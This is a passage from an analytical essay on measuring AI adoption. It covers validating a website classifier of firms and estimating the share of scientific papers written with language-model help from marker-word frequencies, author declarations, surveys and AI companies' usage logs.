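To test the program, two members of the team labelled 228 firms by hand. The program had a precision of 69%, a recall of 80% and an accuracy of 94%, which together imply that it wrongly classified about 4% of the non-users in the test as users. Repeated runs agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88. At a 4% error rate, errors alone would exceed the 3.52% adoption measured in 2023. The error rate among all firms must therefore be lower, perhaps because the test included an unusual number of large firms, whose longer websites offer more chances for a mistake.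 Nobody knows how much lower it is, so the level of adoption remains uncertain.

The growth is also uncertain. The median amount of text per site increased by 56% between the two years, so a firm that used AI in both years had more opportunity to mention it in 2025. Websites also contain marketing language that exaggerates what a firm can do, which the researchers tried to limit by telling the model to reject vague or aspirational statements. The method also misses firms that use AI without advertising it. A dairy farm with lameness cameras, for example, may have no website.

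Pastor-Merino and colleagues compared their 2025 figure of 4.8% with Spain's official survey, which found AI in 5.75% of firms with more than 10 employees in 2023. But their figure includes very small firms. Their results by firm size work out to about 6.3% for firms with at least 10 employees. That is close to the official figure but two years later, so the website method probably undercounts users somewhat if adoption grew in the meantime.

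The same kind of check would work for trade journals. An analyst could take the dairy farms that said in a survey that they used AI and search the journals for their names. If the survey identified 300 farms and the journals had named 12 of them, the journals' recall would be 4%. That would be far too low to estimate how many farms use AI, but the articles could still help date the first installations and identify the products that farmers bought.

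## AI use that papers do not report as a method

Suppose an agronomist scores wheat rust by eye, asks a chatbot for a script that fits a regression, and has it polish the draft's English. The published paper describes visual scoring and a regression, so a keyword search, a classifier and a citation count would all label it non-AI. That label is correct under the definition of AI adoption, because the agronomist analysed the data with an ordinary statistical method. But AI helped to produce the paper, and this kind of help has spread to far more papers than AI methods have.

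Researchers use the wording of papers, authors' declarations, surveys and AI companies' usage logs to estimate how often AI is used but not reported as a method.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Language models overuse certain words. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked twelve of them across six databases and found that "delve" had risen by about 1,500% and "underscore" by about 1,000%. People use these words too, so finding "delve" in a paper doesn't prove that a language model helped write it. But in a large collection of papers, an analyst can compare how often a word appears with how often it would be expected to appear without language models.

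*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles. For each marker word, the study measured the share of papers that contain it at least once, fitted a straight line to the years 2018 to 2022, and extended the line to 2025. For the word "these", the line gives an expected share of 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but the actual share was 50%.

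Several earlier studies reported this kind of gap, here 17 percentage points, as their estimate of AI use. The gap is only a lower bound, because it leaves out assisted abstracts that don't contain "these" and assisted abstracts that would have contained it anyway. If s is the share of abstracts that a model helped to write, then:

Observed frequency = (1 − s) × human frequency + s × model frequency

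s = (observed frequency − human frequency) / (model frequency − human frequency)

Nobody knows the model frequency, meaning the share of assisted abstracts that contain the word, but it can't exceed 100%. Using 100% gives the smallest value that s could have:

s ≥ (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%

To turn this bound into a direct estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contain at least one word from a set. If the set is large enough, nearly every assisted paper contains one of the words, so the model frequency is close to 100% and the bound is close to the true share. But if the set is too large, nearly every unassisted paper contains one as well, leaving no gap to measure. The researchers therefore tried sets of different sizes, drawn from a list of 379 marker words, discarded the sets with large statistical errors, and kept the one that gave the highest bound.

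Other researchers try to measure how often a language model uses particular words. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. The result depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of this type that estimated AI use in computer science abstracts from early 2024, one at 18% and the other at 35%.

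### Nine in ten biomedical papers

The table gives the main estimates for PubMed Central. The passages are random extracts of 255 words, about the length of an abstract.

| Text examined | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Passage from the Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| Passage from the Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |

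The widely quoted 89% is for a single month, and it includes papers that a chatbot drafted entirely as well as papers in which it tidied one paragraph. Studies that used the simple gap had found only 12% to 16% for 2024.

A passage from the Discussion was about twice as likely to show signs of a language model as a passage from the Methods. Authors may need less help with methods, which they can often adapt from their earlier papers. For December 2025, the estimate was 40% for passages taken from anywhere in the paper, but the estimates for the four main sections average about 49% when weighted by typical length. These two figures should be nearly equal, so the estimates are rough, and some are probably still lower bounds.

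The estimates for 2025 range from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea, which suggests that much of the use is for help with English. The collection includes only papers with the four standard sections, so it leaves out most reviews and case reports.

*The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) covers more fields, with 7.3 million articles from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. Siler scored each article by how often it uses 228 marker words and estimated that 57% of articles showed the influence of language models in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Holzwarth and colleagues consider the 57% too low. Siler's method compares the spread of scores before and after 2022, so an assisted paper whose score would have been normal before 2022 doesn't add to the estimate. The different mix of fields and publishers could also explain part of the gap between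 57% and 77%.

Estimates of the share of text written by AI are much lower than estimates of the share of papers containing such text. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) ran an AI-text detector on nearly 12,000 philosophy papers and estimated that AI wrote about 12% of the text. The result would be the same if 60% of papers each contained 20% machine-written text.

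### The frequency nobody can observe

All the word-based estimates depend on an estimate of how scientists would write today without language models. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But they treated the human word frequency as known, so they didn't test its extrapolation, which is the weakest part of the method.

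In their comparison of countries, they used a fixed set of 251 words. The share of papers with at least one of these words rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. The estimate of AI use depends heavily on what that share would have been in 2025 without language models. If it would have reached 84%, the estimate is (0.95 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 69%, close to the 68% they report. If ordinary changes in scientific English would have taken it to 90%, the estimate falls to 50%.

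Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tried the extended-line method on the full text of astronomy papers. With marker words, it estimated that 47% of 2025 papers were written with AI assistance. With neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which chatbots would not be expected to overuse, the estimate was 51%. Saad and Ting attribute the neutral-word result to papers getting longer. The typical paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. A word that occurs on average once in 5,000 words would appear in about 59% of 4,500-word papers and 72% of 6,400-word papers.

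The same problem could inflate the 89% for biomedicine, although nobody seems to have tested that collection with neutral words. It can't affect the 255-word passages, because their length is the same in every year. Of the Discussion passages from December 2025, 68% showed signs of a model. If the extended line predicts vocabulary correctly, at least about that share of the papers must have had some AI assistance.

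Saad and Ting estimate the share of AI-assisted writing in astronomy from how often marker words occur relative to a paper's length. They analysed 207,111 papers from 2015 to mid-2026. Papers from before 2020 provide the rate for unassisted writing, and 392 papers whose authors say they used a language model provide the rate for assisted writing. Suppose marker words are 2.5 times as common in current papers as before 2020, and 4 times as common in the papers with declared use. The assisted share is then (2.5 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 50%. If unassisted authors now use the words 1.25 times as often as before 2020, the share is (2.5 − 1.25) / (4 − 1.25) = 45%.

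The real model is more elaborate, but it needs the same assumption about unassisted writing. Saad and Ting ran it with three:

- If the slow rise in marker words before 2020 continued, a model helped with 54% of papers in 2025, give or take 8 percentage points.
- If the rise stopped in 2020, the share is 80%.
- If marker words drifted as neutral words did, the share is in between.

They prefer the first because it is the most cautious, and none of their other variations took the estimate below 36%. But the 392 papers may be unusual. If their authors use marker words twice as heavily as those who use a model without mentioning it, the estimate rises by 22 points.

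telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, a blog post by a journal editor, objects that language was changing long before 2022 and proposes comparing 2006–2010 with 2011–2015. Saad and Ting do allow for change, but only by assuming its course. An analyst could extend the trend from the earlier period, see how much AI use the method reports for years when there was none, and learn how far such extensions usually miss.

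Marker words are also becoming less useful. "Delve" peaked in astronomy papers in 2024, after it had become notorious, while "underscore" was still rising in 2026. In the model, assisted papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023 but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. Assuming a constant ratio could make AI use appear to fall. Saad and Ting estimate that the assisted share reached 87% in the first half of 2026. But they also report that marker words were about 2.5 times as common as expected across all papers that year, which is impossible if assisted papers used them only 1.5 times as often. Unless the two multiples have different baselines, one of them is wrong, so the 54% estimate for 2025 is safer to quote than the 87%.

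### What authors declare

Many journals allow authors to use a chatbot for writing if they disclose it. Saad and Ting searched for sentences in which authors state that they used a language model, excluding mentions of the Gemini telescopes and of colleagues named Claude. They found these statements in 26 papers from 2023, 153 from 2025 and 175 from the first half of 2026. Almost all the statements mention grammar, clarity or language editing.

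The search found declarations in 0.81% of papers from 2025, or one for about every 66 papers that show signs of a model. This ratio is uncertain because the search may have missed some declarations. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers without a detected declaration and found no misses, but a sample of that size can only rule out a miss rate above 2%. If the search had missed declarations in 2% of papers, the true share would be 2.8% and the ratio about one in 19. Even then, most authors who use a model don't declare it, so a count of declarations would greatly underestimate AI use in astronomy.

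Anonymous surveys get higher figures. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing, and find its agreement with their own results reassuring. The comparison is loose because the survey counts people while Holzwarth and colleagues count papers, and a paper with six authors can show traces of a chatbot even if only one of them used it.

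### Usage logs and surveys by AI companies

Chatbot logs record how scientists use AI before they submit a paper, including for work that leaves no trace in the text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published studies of their own product's logs in the autumn of 2026.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, examined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week. They used general chatbots mostly for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for tasks such as prediction and simulation. They used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants, so the figure for daily use includes both work that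 a paper would report as a method and work that it would not.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan that OpenAI offers to academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, a figure that includes anyone who sent at least three messages on the subject. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese newspaper report, relays other researchers' criticisms that the participants were already interested in AI and that nobody could check the program that classified the messages, because OpenAI's team did not read them. About 45% of the 251 participants who answered a survey said they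 had to spend time checking or correcting ChatGPT's answers.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. A scientist who writes with Claude and codes with ChatGPT appears in both companies' logs, but neither log shows all of that person's AI use. The companies also sell the products they are studying, so they have an interest in high figures for use and time saved. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the logs.

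Totals from the logs, like publication counts, need a denominator. OpenAI (2026) reports that weekly ChatGPT messages on advanced science and mathematics rose by about 47% during 2025, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. Students may have sent many of these messages. If total ChatGPT messages grew by more than 47%, the share on these subjects fell.

### Assisted writing and AI methods

In biomedicine, the estimated share of papers with AI-assisted writing rose from 19% to 77% in two years. AI methods are unlikely to spread that fast, because an author needs only a chatbot account to get help with English, while to train or test a model, a radiology department needs scans, diagnoses and people who can do the work. Signs of AI-assisted writing in a Methods section also don't show whether the researchers used AI methods, since they only indicate who worded the description.

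Declarations of AI use can inflate a count of papers that use AI methods. A full-text search for "ChatGPT" will find papers whose authors declared using it only to correct their grammar. In a field where 1% of papers use an AI method, declarations in another 0.8% would nearly double the count.

The opposite error, missing a paper that used AI, is harder to detect. If an agronomist had a chatbot extract yields from 500 old field reports and the paper says only "we extracted yields", no AI label will find it. Chatbot logs show that scientists use chatbots for analysis, which suggests that such cases exist, but no log links a conversation to a published paper. An analyst could choose 200 papers without an AI label at random and ask their authors whether they used AI to collect or analyse data. If the answer was yes for five papers, that would suggest a rate of 2.5% among unlabelled papers, a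 large addition in a field where the labels find AI in only 4% of papers.
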